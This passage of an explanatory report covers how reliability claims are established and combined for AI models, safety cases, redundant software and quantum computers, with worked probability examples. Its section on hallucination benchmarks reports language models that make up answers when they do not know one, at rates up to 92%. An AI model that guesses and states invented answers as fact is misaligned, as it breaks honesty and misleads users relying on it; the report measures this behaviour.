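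Salako and Muhammad call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute". A prior that is conservative for one claim may be optimistic for another, so an assessor can't reuse one pessimistic prior for every claim. The method is also conservative only about the prior. It still assumes that the tests are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can change the answer significantly.

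### How sure a model is of its own answers

A language model can attach a probability to its answer, either by stating one or through the probabilities it assigns to the words in the answer. The model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it marks as 90% likely are correct.

Good calibration is useful, but it doesn't limit how often a model fails. Suppose a perfectly calibrated chatbot answers 1,000 questions, stating 99% confidence in 900 of its answers and 60% in the other 100. It will get about 9 of the first group wrong and 40 of the second, so it fails about 5% of the time. The company running it could let it answer only the 900, which would reduce failures to 1 in 100 answers. To reach 1 in 1,000 this way, the company would need answers marked 99.9% and evidence that this figure is accurate. Collecting that evidence would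 still take 2,995 tests of just those answers without a failure.

Calibration is also an average over a set of questions. A chatbot that states 90% confidence in every answer may be right every time about refunds and 80% of the time about tax. It looks perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two, but it is overconfident for a customer who only asks about tax. Methods such as conformal prediction, which a later section covers, turn a model's scores into statistical guarantees that hold under certain assumptions.

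Many models answer when they would do better to decline. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that benchmarks encourage this when they reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones. Its AA-Omniscience test asks difficult factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate". This is the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right, including those it declined. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explains that it is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

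Models differ widely in how often they make up an answer when they don't know one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Among older models, it was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. A model that knows more may still guess often. Vice reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model tested at the time, had a rate of 91%.

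A guessing rate records whether a model answered, not how sure it was, so it doesn't measure calibration. It isn't a failure rate either. A model that gets 60% of questions right and guesses on 50% of the rest answers 20% of all questions wrong. One that gets 20% right and guesses on 10% of the rest answers 8% wrong. If declining also counts as a failure, the first model fails on 40% of questions and the second on 80%, so the ranking reverses. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that knows very little can still get a rate that low by declining almost every question it can't answer.

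### The chance that the argument is wrong

The auditor's question is what happens if an assumption behind the figures is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined it for scientific reports that give catastrophes a tiny probability. Such a report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Readers need the probability of disaster whether or not it is sound:

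P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A)

Here X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed.

Suppose the makers of a shutdown system claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per demand, or one in a billion. Give their argument a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and suppose that the system fails once in 1,000 demands if there is one. The chance of failure on a demand is then

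0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The 10⁻⁵ figure is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so improving the claim to one in a trillion would barely change it. The figure is an average over what the observer doesn't know, and is not the failure rate of any actual machine. A regulator who approved a hundred different systems on arguments of this quality should expect one of them to fail once in 1,000 demands.

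A 1% chance of a flaw in a risk assessment is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics for risk assessments, but they cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were slips in rounding or copying. Small error rates add up in long arguments. One safety analysis for a particle collider needed about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of a mistake. Experts in a hard science can also get a high-stakes calculation wrong. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8, because their model neglected the contribution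 of one form of lithium.

The failure rate if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has a good idea of it for colliders. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as their own best example shows. The collider at Brookhaven in New York operated for five years under a safety analysis that treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. When two researchers corrected the mistake, they estimated the risk at below 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the original bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹.

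Engineers are often better placed than physicists here, because they may have test results that don't depend on the argument. After about 3,000 demands without a failure, 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable stand-in for the second failure rate, subject to the earlier reservations about reading a confidence bound as a belief. After 300,000, it would be 1 in 100,000, and the overall figure would drop to about 10⁻⁷. These estimates hold only if the flaw doesn't also undermine the tests. A wrong specification would undermine them, because the testers would be checking for the wrong thing.

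Uncertainty about an argument can raise a claimed risk of 10⁻⁹ much more than it can lower it, because there is almost no room below 10⁻⁹. With a moderate estimate, it could just as easily lower the risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even a reader who gives the paper only a 10% chance of being right should put the shutdown system's failure rate at about 10⁻⁶, which is still a thousand times the claimed rate.

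They suggest adding a second, independent argument. If it also has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in 10,000, and the overall figure falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁷. A safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a bigger machine near Geneva, similarly used three layers of argument. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the report, later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Three independent arguments that are each 99% reliable would all be flawed one time in a million, so they can't justify a probability anywhere near 10⁻⁴⁰ on their own.

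### Putting numbers on an assurance case

Safety engineers often lay out the whole argument as an assurance case, with a claim such as "this system is safe enough to deploy" at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in part of an assurance case for an advanced AI model. That part claims that if the model makes a new type of cyberattack possible, the developer will detect this and take the model offline within seven days. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off.

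Barrett and colleagues assigned made-up but moderate probabilities, from 60% to 90%, to seven pieces of the argument. Multiplying them gave 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. To reach 95%, each piece would need a probability of about 99.3%, and the seven pieces were only a small fragment of a much larger case. They doubt that anyone could honestly be that sure of such claims.

Part of the trouble is that multiplying confidences can give a more careful case a lower score. If an engineer splits one vague step into four well-explained ones, the calculation gains three more factors below 1. Bloomfield and Rushby, who introduced the method, no longer recommend it for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they first ask how the narrower claims support the broader one. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate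 analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods miss different things, the calculation multiplies the doubts instead, and 5% times 10% is 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. In the seven-day example every stage has to succeed, so multiplying the confidences is correct and the low result stands.

The formula used to combine confidences can matter more than the confidences themselves. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, and the claim they support can have a confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the three are related.

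Their new method multiplies the 99.5% by their confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent and sufficient. If that confidence is 90%, the total is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Extra evidence shouldn't weaken a case, but it does here because the calculation gives the test results no weight if the evidence isn't independent. Their formula for evidence that overlaps completely would keep the 95%.

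Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, whose critique Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, examined 12 ways of quantifying confidence and constructed examples in which these methods produce implausible results. In one, reducing confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should check the logic of a safety case first and calculate nothing until it passes. This would stop a case that relies on a hazard list almost certain to be incomplete, but it helps less when assessors mistakenly accept a false claim.

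Other methods avoid a single probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one that counts objections, so 8|10 means engineers have resolved eight of the ten they raised. The count doesn't show whether the remaining two are trivial or fatal. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) splits each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, for instance 0.76, 0.10 and 0.14. This separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence, which a single probability of 50% does not.

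Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. They want the assurance argument so well supported that no credible new doubt would change the decision, with any remaining risks written down and deliberately accepted. They use probabilities mainly for less critical systems, where a developer has to decide how much assurance is worth paying for.

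Stating confidence as a number can prevent misunderstanding, but the number can be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which a number would have prevented. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, while engineers had serious worries about the seals. Diemert and Weber (2026) note in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that the extra effort of quantifying confidence has put practitioners off these methods.

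The hardest part is finding sound probabilities for the claims at the bottom of the tree. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster whose sunny forecasts have been right 19 times in 20. But a forecaster is tested every day, and safety cases for advanced AI have no comparable record. They propose using a panel of language models in place of experts to estimate the probabilities, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. The estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may well make the same errors.

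For some claims there may be nothing to base an estimate on. The seven-day plan exists because nobody can test a model in advance for a kind of attack nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues point out that if assessors doubt whether monitoring would catch such an attack in time, they have to estimate the risk from that gap, which requires knowing something about the attack.

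## From parts to whole systems, and from one use to millions

Suppose a chemist asks a computer system how strongly a drug binds to a protein. An AI planner turns the request into a precise calculation, a quantum subroutine carries it out, and a classical checker (an ordinary program) accepts or rejects the answer. Nobody has tested the whole system, but each part has its own reliability statement.

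| Part | What counts as a failure | Failures per job, at most | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI planner | Sets up the wrong calculation | 1 in 500 | 98% |
| Quantum subroutine | Gets the calculation wrong | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| Classical checker | Accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one | 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

If a job succeeds only when all three parts do, its chance of failure is at most the sum of theirs:

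P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

Statisticians call this the union bound. Here it gives 0.2% + 1% + 0.1% = 1.3%. The bound holds even if the parts don't fail independently. If their failures overlap, the sum counts some failed jobs more than once, so it can be too high but never too low. When failures are rare, the sum is usually close to the true rate. With independent failures, the exact figure here would be 1.297%.

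The confidence levels combine in the same way. The three test procedures give a false bound at most 2%, 1% and 2% of the time, so all three bounds are true at least 95% of the time, and the company can claim the 1.3% at 95% confidence. If it had tested each part at 95% confidence, it could claim only 85% confidence for the whole system.

Splitting the permitted failures among many parts requires far more tests than raising the confidence level for each part. With a hundred parts, raising each one's confidence level from 95% to 99.95% takes about two and a half times as many failure-free tests, while cutting each one's permitted failures to a hundredth takes a hundred times as many.

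The result also depends on what the company counts as a failure of the whole system. Suppose it counts only wrong answers that reach the chemist, not rejected ones. A wrong answer can reach the chemist only if the planner set up the wrong calculation or the checker accepted a wrong answer, so the bound falls to 0.3%, at 96% confidence. The bound no longer includes the quantum subroutine's errors, which only affect how often the company has to repeat a job.

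This assumes that each part's reliability statement holds for the inputs it receives inside the system. If the quantum subroutine was tested only on small molecules and the planner sends it large ones, the 1 in 100 figure no longer applies.

A system can also fail because of a mistake in how its parts fit together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers moved fuel between the tanks, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The chosen computer worked out the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both computers had failed. The mistake was in the rule for deciding which computer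 was healthy, so testing each part against its own requirements would not have revealed it.

### Long chains of steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a task of 100 independent steps only about 37% of the time, by the formula for completing a whole job, (1 − p)^m. To complete 95% of such tasks, it can fail on only about 1 step in 1,950. The union bound gives no useful limit on the 99% agent's failure rate, because adding 100 chances of 1% gives 100%.

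The 37% figure assumes that steps fail independently. At the same 99% success rate per step, the agent would complete 99% of its tasks if every step failed in 1% of them and no step failed in the rest, but it would complete none if every task contained exactly one failed step. A company that wants to know how often its agent finishes the job should therefore test whole tasks.

Agents can also notice mistakes and try again. Suppose the agent notices 90% of its failed steps and retries each once, with the usual 99% chance of success. It then completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks, up from 37%. Most of the remaining failures are mistakes it never noticed. If half of the retries repeat the original mistake because whatever misled the agent is still there, it completes only 58%. Retrying also doesn't help with a step the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment to the wrong person.

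Recovery is harder in a quantum computer. *Dependable classical-quantum computing systems engineering* (Giusto, Núñez-Corrales and colleagues, 2025) points out that rerunning a job can help against occasional disturbances such as radiation, if something detects them, but not against the qubits' inherent tendency to lose their state, which affects every run. A quantum program also can't save a copy of its progress and resume from there, as an ordinary program can, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Quantum error correction instead repairs errors during the computation. Reliability then depends on the error rate that remains after correction, called the "logical" error rate, which the next section covers.

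### A billion users

If a system fails once in a million requests, someone who makes one request a week for 50 years has about a 0.26% chance of ever experiencing a failure. When 1.2 billion people each make one request a week, about 1,200 requests fail every week.

To expect fewer than one failure a week, the provider would need a failure rate below 1 in 1.2 billion. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3.6 billion tests without a failure. The service would handle that many requests in three weeks, but only after its release.

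The average is 1,200 failures a week whether or not the failures are independent, but independence affects how they are spread over time. The same average could come from 1,200 unrelated mistakes every week, or from 999 weeks without a failure followed by a bad update that causes 1.2 million at once. A company could probably correct 1,200 mistaken refunds a week, but 1.2 million at once might bankrupt it.

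Engineers can also start with the number of failures they will tolerate and work backwards. Littlewood and Rushby report one such explanation of aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are a hundred ways to lose an aircraft. Each of these can occur only about once in a billion hours if the expected number of such failures over the fleet's lifetime is to stay at about one. This calculation uses the union bound in reverse, and an AI provider could use the same method to set a target for each kind of failure.

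### Why backups fail together

Redundancy is the usual way to aim for very low failure rates. If two systems each fail independently on 1 demand in 1,000, both fail on only 1 in a million. But two copies of the same program fail on the same inputs, so the pair is no more reliable than one. When several systems fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Having different people write each program might avoid this. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases.

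Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more should have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

The programmers had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Programs from different universities also shared failures.

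Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had studied one small program and concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

Littlewood and Rushby explain why programs written independently need not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, so when one program fails, the demand is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too. In symbols,

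P(both fail) = pA · pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pA and pB are the two failure rates, θA and θB are the programs' chances of failing on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how far these chances rise and fall together. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the others. Each then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but both fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

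### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while 115 would have been expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

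Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, taking the majority answer, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the other 32% failed about 416 times each, more than the average single program. If the failures had been independent, groups would have averaged less than one failure.

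Using different models helps more than asking one model repeatedly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

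On questions of fact, a vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

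Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, as do models from the same developer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They measured how similar 38 models' writing was by compressing pairs of texts together, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and those with the least similar scored 0.086. Choosing models that write differently therefore seems worthwhile, although their errors still aren't independent.

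Copies of one model can also share errors because of how people run them. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when each answer was drawn separately. The errors were linked when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) or worked examples in the prompt. Testers can vary both the seed and the examples. If a company gives every copy of its chatbot the same instructions, those instructions could cause many copies to fail together.

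Without evidence about how two systems fail together, the safe upper bound on the pair's failure rate is the failure rate of the more reliable system. A company can test the pair directly, but that takes as many failure-free tests as a single system would need.

### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply probabilities after all. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor, inspired the case. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

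For something that simple, engineers might be able to argue that it contains no dangerous design faults at all and so will never fail because of one, however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby call this perfection. If pA is the main system's failure rate and pB is now the probability that the backup is *not* perfect, then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

For both systems to fail, the main system must fail on this demand and the backup must be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails whenever the main system does. The main system's failure doesn't make the backup more likely to be imperfect. It suggests that this demand is hard, but whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on the demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, which wouldn't be valid for two systems that both fail occasionally.

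Assessors have to estimate pA and pB, which the argument treats as known, and one misunderstanding about what the reactor needs could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both systems, which makes the bound roughly C + pA × pB. With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the total is 2 in 100,000. Improving both systems to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

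They also describe a method, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that works even if the assessor's doubts about the two systems are not independent. An assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that pB is too, can be 85% sure that both systems fail together on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, just as they did for the planner, the subroutine and the checker.

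The same arrangement could work for some AI systems. A few lines of code could block any refund larger than the disputed bill. If the billing chatbot attempts such a refund in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the code has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance of an excessive refund is at most 1 in 100,000 per conversation. But if everyone uses the same code, a fault could affect every conversation. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, there is a 99% chance of no excessive refunds and a 1% chance of a fault that allows up to 1.2 million every week.

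This only works for properties that a simple program can check, and no short program can recognise all materially wrong advice. Estimating pB also requires judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of doing it. Proof can help, as a later section explains, but if testing or analysis reveals a fault in the backup, the claim that it is perfect fails, and they say that engineers must replace the whole backup. Adding a backup also creates a risk of shutting the reactor down when nothing is wrong.

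### Combining quantum and classical computers

The union bound requires a failure rate per job for each part, but these figures are often missing for systems that combine quantum and classical computers. In *Architecting Hybrid Quantum-Classical Software Systems*, Aparicio-Morales, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues (2026) consider a service that searches sensor data for anomalies. They set separate limits on how often the service fails and how many wrong quantum results it produces per request, but give no confidence level for either. They also note that suppliers describe their machines with different metrics. They compare quantum computers using CLOPS, which measures how fast a machine runs circuits, not how often its results are correct.

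Giusto and colleagues propose something closer to a reliability statement. They call a quantum result reproducible if

Pr(H(f, g) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where f and g are two distributions of outputs, such as the expected and the observed one, and H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The tolerance ε says how different the outputs may be, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. They leave open which values a real application needs. Because the machine's noise drifts, yesterday's result may not hold today.

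Running more shots doesn't remove device noise. Catak, Seo and Cali (2025), in *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, distinguish it from shot noise, which comes from using a limited number of shots and shrinks as the number grows. If device noise changes the probability of an output from 50% to 53%, a million shots will give an estimate very close to 53% instead of the correct 50%. Catak and colleagues call for shared metrics, benchmarks and routes to certification.

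When a combined system fails, it can be hard to tell which part caused the failure. Núñez-Corrales says that engineers generally can't trace faults effectively while a quantum program is running, and Giusto and colleagues say that quantum faults have no established classification like the one for conventional computers. Núñez-Corrales suggests borrowing a method from civil engineers, who estimate how likely a structure is to suffer damage at each level of stress, then how much the damage would cost and how long repairs would take. For a quantum computer, the stress might be noise or excessive voltage.

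A particle from space can flip a bit in an ordinary computer, and the program may carry on and give a wrong answer with no visible sign of failure. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Qubits are much more sensitive. Giusto and colleagues cite a Google experiment in which radiation disturbed a 25-qubit device every few tens of seconds, whereas the Titan supercomputer, with 14,000 nodes, had an error about once every few hours. In superconducting devices, the energy from a strike spreads across the chip, so one particle can be a common cause of failure for many qubits.

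Monitors can also miss a failure because of where they are placed. *Observational Indistinguishability and Integrity Blind Regions in Hybrid Quantum-Classical Workflows* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a network intrusion detector whose accuracy is measured against a file of correct answers. If somebody corrupts that file, the reported accuracy changes although the detector does not, and monitors on the inputs and predictions detect nothing unusual. A digital signature proves that the file is authentic, but not that its answers are matched to the right predictions.

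In simulations, a statistical monitor designed to limit false alarms caught only 343 of 2,700 corruptions that changed the reported accuracy. Comparing the reported accuracy with a trusted record of the original accuracy would catch all of them. To detect every change to the answers, including swaps that leave the accuracy unchanged, an auditor must compare the answers item by item with a trusted copy. If the same people control both the answers and the copy, they can replace both with matching versions, and no check within the system will detect it.

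## How a quantum computation can be checked

The drug-binding system in the last section used an ordinary program to accept or reject the quantum subroutine's answers. For many quantum computations, nobody knows how to write such a program, so users need some other reason to trust the result. Researchers have found several such reasons, but these support different claims, and most depend on assumptions about how the machine fails.

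### When more runs help

A quantum computer's result can be wrong because the algorithm is random, because noise disturbs the hardware, or because the user corrects for the noise with a mistaken model of it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Computing* (Bennink, Burkovska and colleagues, 2026) divides hardware noise into coherent noise, such as a gate that always turns a qubit slightly too far, and incoherent noise, which comes from random disturbances in the surroundings.

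Running more shots only helps with the randomness of the algorithm. Suppose a perfect machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 2/3 on each run, and the user takes the majority answer from k independent runs. The majority can be wrong only if the share of correct answers falls at least 1/6 short of the expected 2/3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that a shortfall of t or more has a probability of at most exp(−2kt²). With t = 1/6, this gives

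P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−k/18)

After 100 runs, the probability that the majority answer is wrong is at most 0.4%, and after 373 runs it is at most one in a billion. Showing a failure rate that low by testing alone would take 3 billion tests. The user needs only 373 runs because a proof about the algorithm has already established that each run is correct with probability at least 2/3.

That proof doesn't cover noise. Some noise only dilutes the answer. If it replaces nine results in ten with a coin toss, each run has a 51.7% chance of being right, and the user needs about 37,300 runs instead of 373.

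Biased noise is worse, because extra runs can make the user more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is yes, and the hardware turns 30% of yeses into noes but never turns noes into yeses. Each run is right only 47% of the time. The majority of 373 runs is wrong about 90% of the time, and the majority of 3,731 runs is wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

A user who knows about the bias can correct for it. The machine will return yes in 47% of runs when the right answer is yes and in 23% when it is no, so the user can set the dividing line at 35% instead of 50%. But if the hardware has drifted and now loses half of its yeses, it will return yes in only 33% of runs when the right answer is yes. That is below the user's dividing line, so more runs will again lead to the wrong answer.

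Real noise models leave out some disturbances. For example, engineers typically assume that a qubit disturbs only its immediate neighbours. In *Toward Covert Quantum Computing*, Anderson, Datta and Bash (2026) tested this assumption on a 54-qubit IQM chip and a 156-qubit IBM chip. On both they found disturbances that reached further, which they suspect come from leaking control lines.

### Checking the answer itself

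Some answers, such as the factors of a large number, are easy to check even if the machine that produced them is unreliable. If a quantum computer finds the right factors in only 1 run in 1,000, about 20,700 runs reduce the chance of never finding them to one in a billion. Noise increases the number of runs needed, but wrong answers still fail the check.

In December 2025 the physicist John Preskill noted that quantum computers could not yet factor numbers that ordinary computers cannot. His talk *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers) cites an estimate that attacking today's encryption would take just under a million qubits, down from an earlier estimate of 20 million.

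For other problems, users can rank answers but not verify them. *A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM and the quantum computer maker Pasqal, gives the example of finding a molecule's lowest possible energy. Apart from statistical error, some methods never give an energy below the true minimum, so the lower of two answers is closer to the truth. This comparison can show that a quantum computer did better than a classical method, but not how far either answer is from the true minimum, so a chemist who needs the energy to within 1% can't tell whether the better answer is good enough. The ranking also becomes unreliable if the method estimates the energy from a limited number of shots, because the estimate can then fall below the true minimum by chance.

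Testers can also use a "peaked" circuit, which makes one output unusually likely, and hide which output it is. A working quantum computer finds it in a few runs, as the company BlueQubit demonstrated on a Quantinuum machine. This shows that the machine can run that circuit and is good evidence about similar circuits, but it doesn't verify a customer's computation. Google has proposed comparing the results of two quantum computers instead. Agreement would be reassuring, but two machines can share a flaw, as the students' separately written programs did.

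### Correcting errors as they happen

When users can't check the answer, they can try to make sure the computation ran correctly. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking the majority. If each copy flips 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

A quantum computer can't copy a qubit's unknown state, so quantum error correction spreads the information in one "logical" qubit across many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures groups of physical qubits to detect errors without revealing the stored information. A program called a decoder then uses the results to calculate what to correct. The physical error rate is how often the components fail, and the logical error rate is how often the protected information ends up wrong despite correction. A machine is fault-tolerant if it can keep correcting errors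 while it computes, even though the correction steps are faulty too.

Adding physical qubits lets a code correct more errors but also gives the machine more parts that can fail. According to the threshold theorem, the extra qubits help if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th. For many codes the logical error rate p_L then follows

p_L ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where d is the code's distance. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so it takes at least (d + 1)/2 to defeat it. Each increase of 2 in the distance divides the logical error rate by p_th/p, which physicists write as Λ.

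Error correction helps little when the physical error rate is only slightly below the threshold. In simulations of the surface code, a popular design for chips, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found a threshold of 0.7–0.8%. At a physical error rate of 0.5%, raising the distance from 3 to 17 reduced logical errors only about 15-fold. By the formula, the same increase would reduce them ten-million-fold if the physical error rate were a tenth of the threshold.

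Quantinuum's Helios, a 98-qubit machine that uses charged barium atoms as qubits, has the lowest logical error rate so far. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored logical qubits through 20 rounds of error checking. They estimated 550 errors per million rounds at distance 3, 38 at distance 5 and 5 at distance 7, so Λ was about 12. For comparison, Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives 772 errors per million rounds for Google's Willow chip.

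The figure of 5 per million comes from three failures in 29,000 shots, and the paper's error bars have a confidence level of 68%. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is about 13 per million. That is still far lower than Willow's rate, but a buyer who needs a reliability statement should use the 95% bound.

Storing information is also easier than computing with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) quotes the physicist Steven Flammia, who was not involved in the work, as saying it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations. It adds that a simple operation between two logical qubits failed about 70 times per million, roughly ten times as often as the memory. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the team tested the operations only up to distance 5, where the memory's error rate was 38 per million.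 But the operations were all Clifford gates, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, and a useful quantum computer also needs other gates.

Superconducting chips need more improvement. *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑* (王, 2026) reports that a team led from the University of Science and Technology of China demonstrated a full set of logical Clifford gates on a 107-qubit chip in December 2026. The gate linking two logical qubits had an average fidelity of 64%, and the two single-qubit gates about 85%. These figures include errors in preparing and measuring the qubits, according to IT之家's *我国科学家取得量子纠错突破*. The team used only a distance-3 code, and its simulations suggest that larger codes would clearly help if physical error rates fell by about half.

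Long computations need much lower error rates than any of these. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. Reaching that rate from 5 per million would take about six more twelvefold reductions, using codes much larger than any tested on Helios. Checking the rate directly would take 3 trillion error-free rounds, so the claim will depend on the scaling formula.

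The formula may not hold that far. *Closed form logical error rate approximations for surface codes* (Regev, Dilley and Bennink, 2026) finds that the returns from increasing a code's distance diminish quickly beyond a certain point, even if physical errors are independent and equally likely. Errors that strike many qubits together are a bigger problem. If a burst of radiation defeats a code of any size once in a billion rounds, adding qubits can't bring the logical error rate below one in a billion per round. Such bursts limit the code's reliability in the same way that common causes of failure limit the reliability of a reactor's two shutdown systems. Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlations between errors more than one round apart, but their distance-7 test covered only 580,000 rounds, too few to reveal such rare events.

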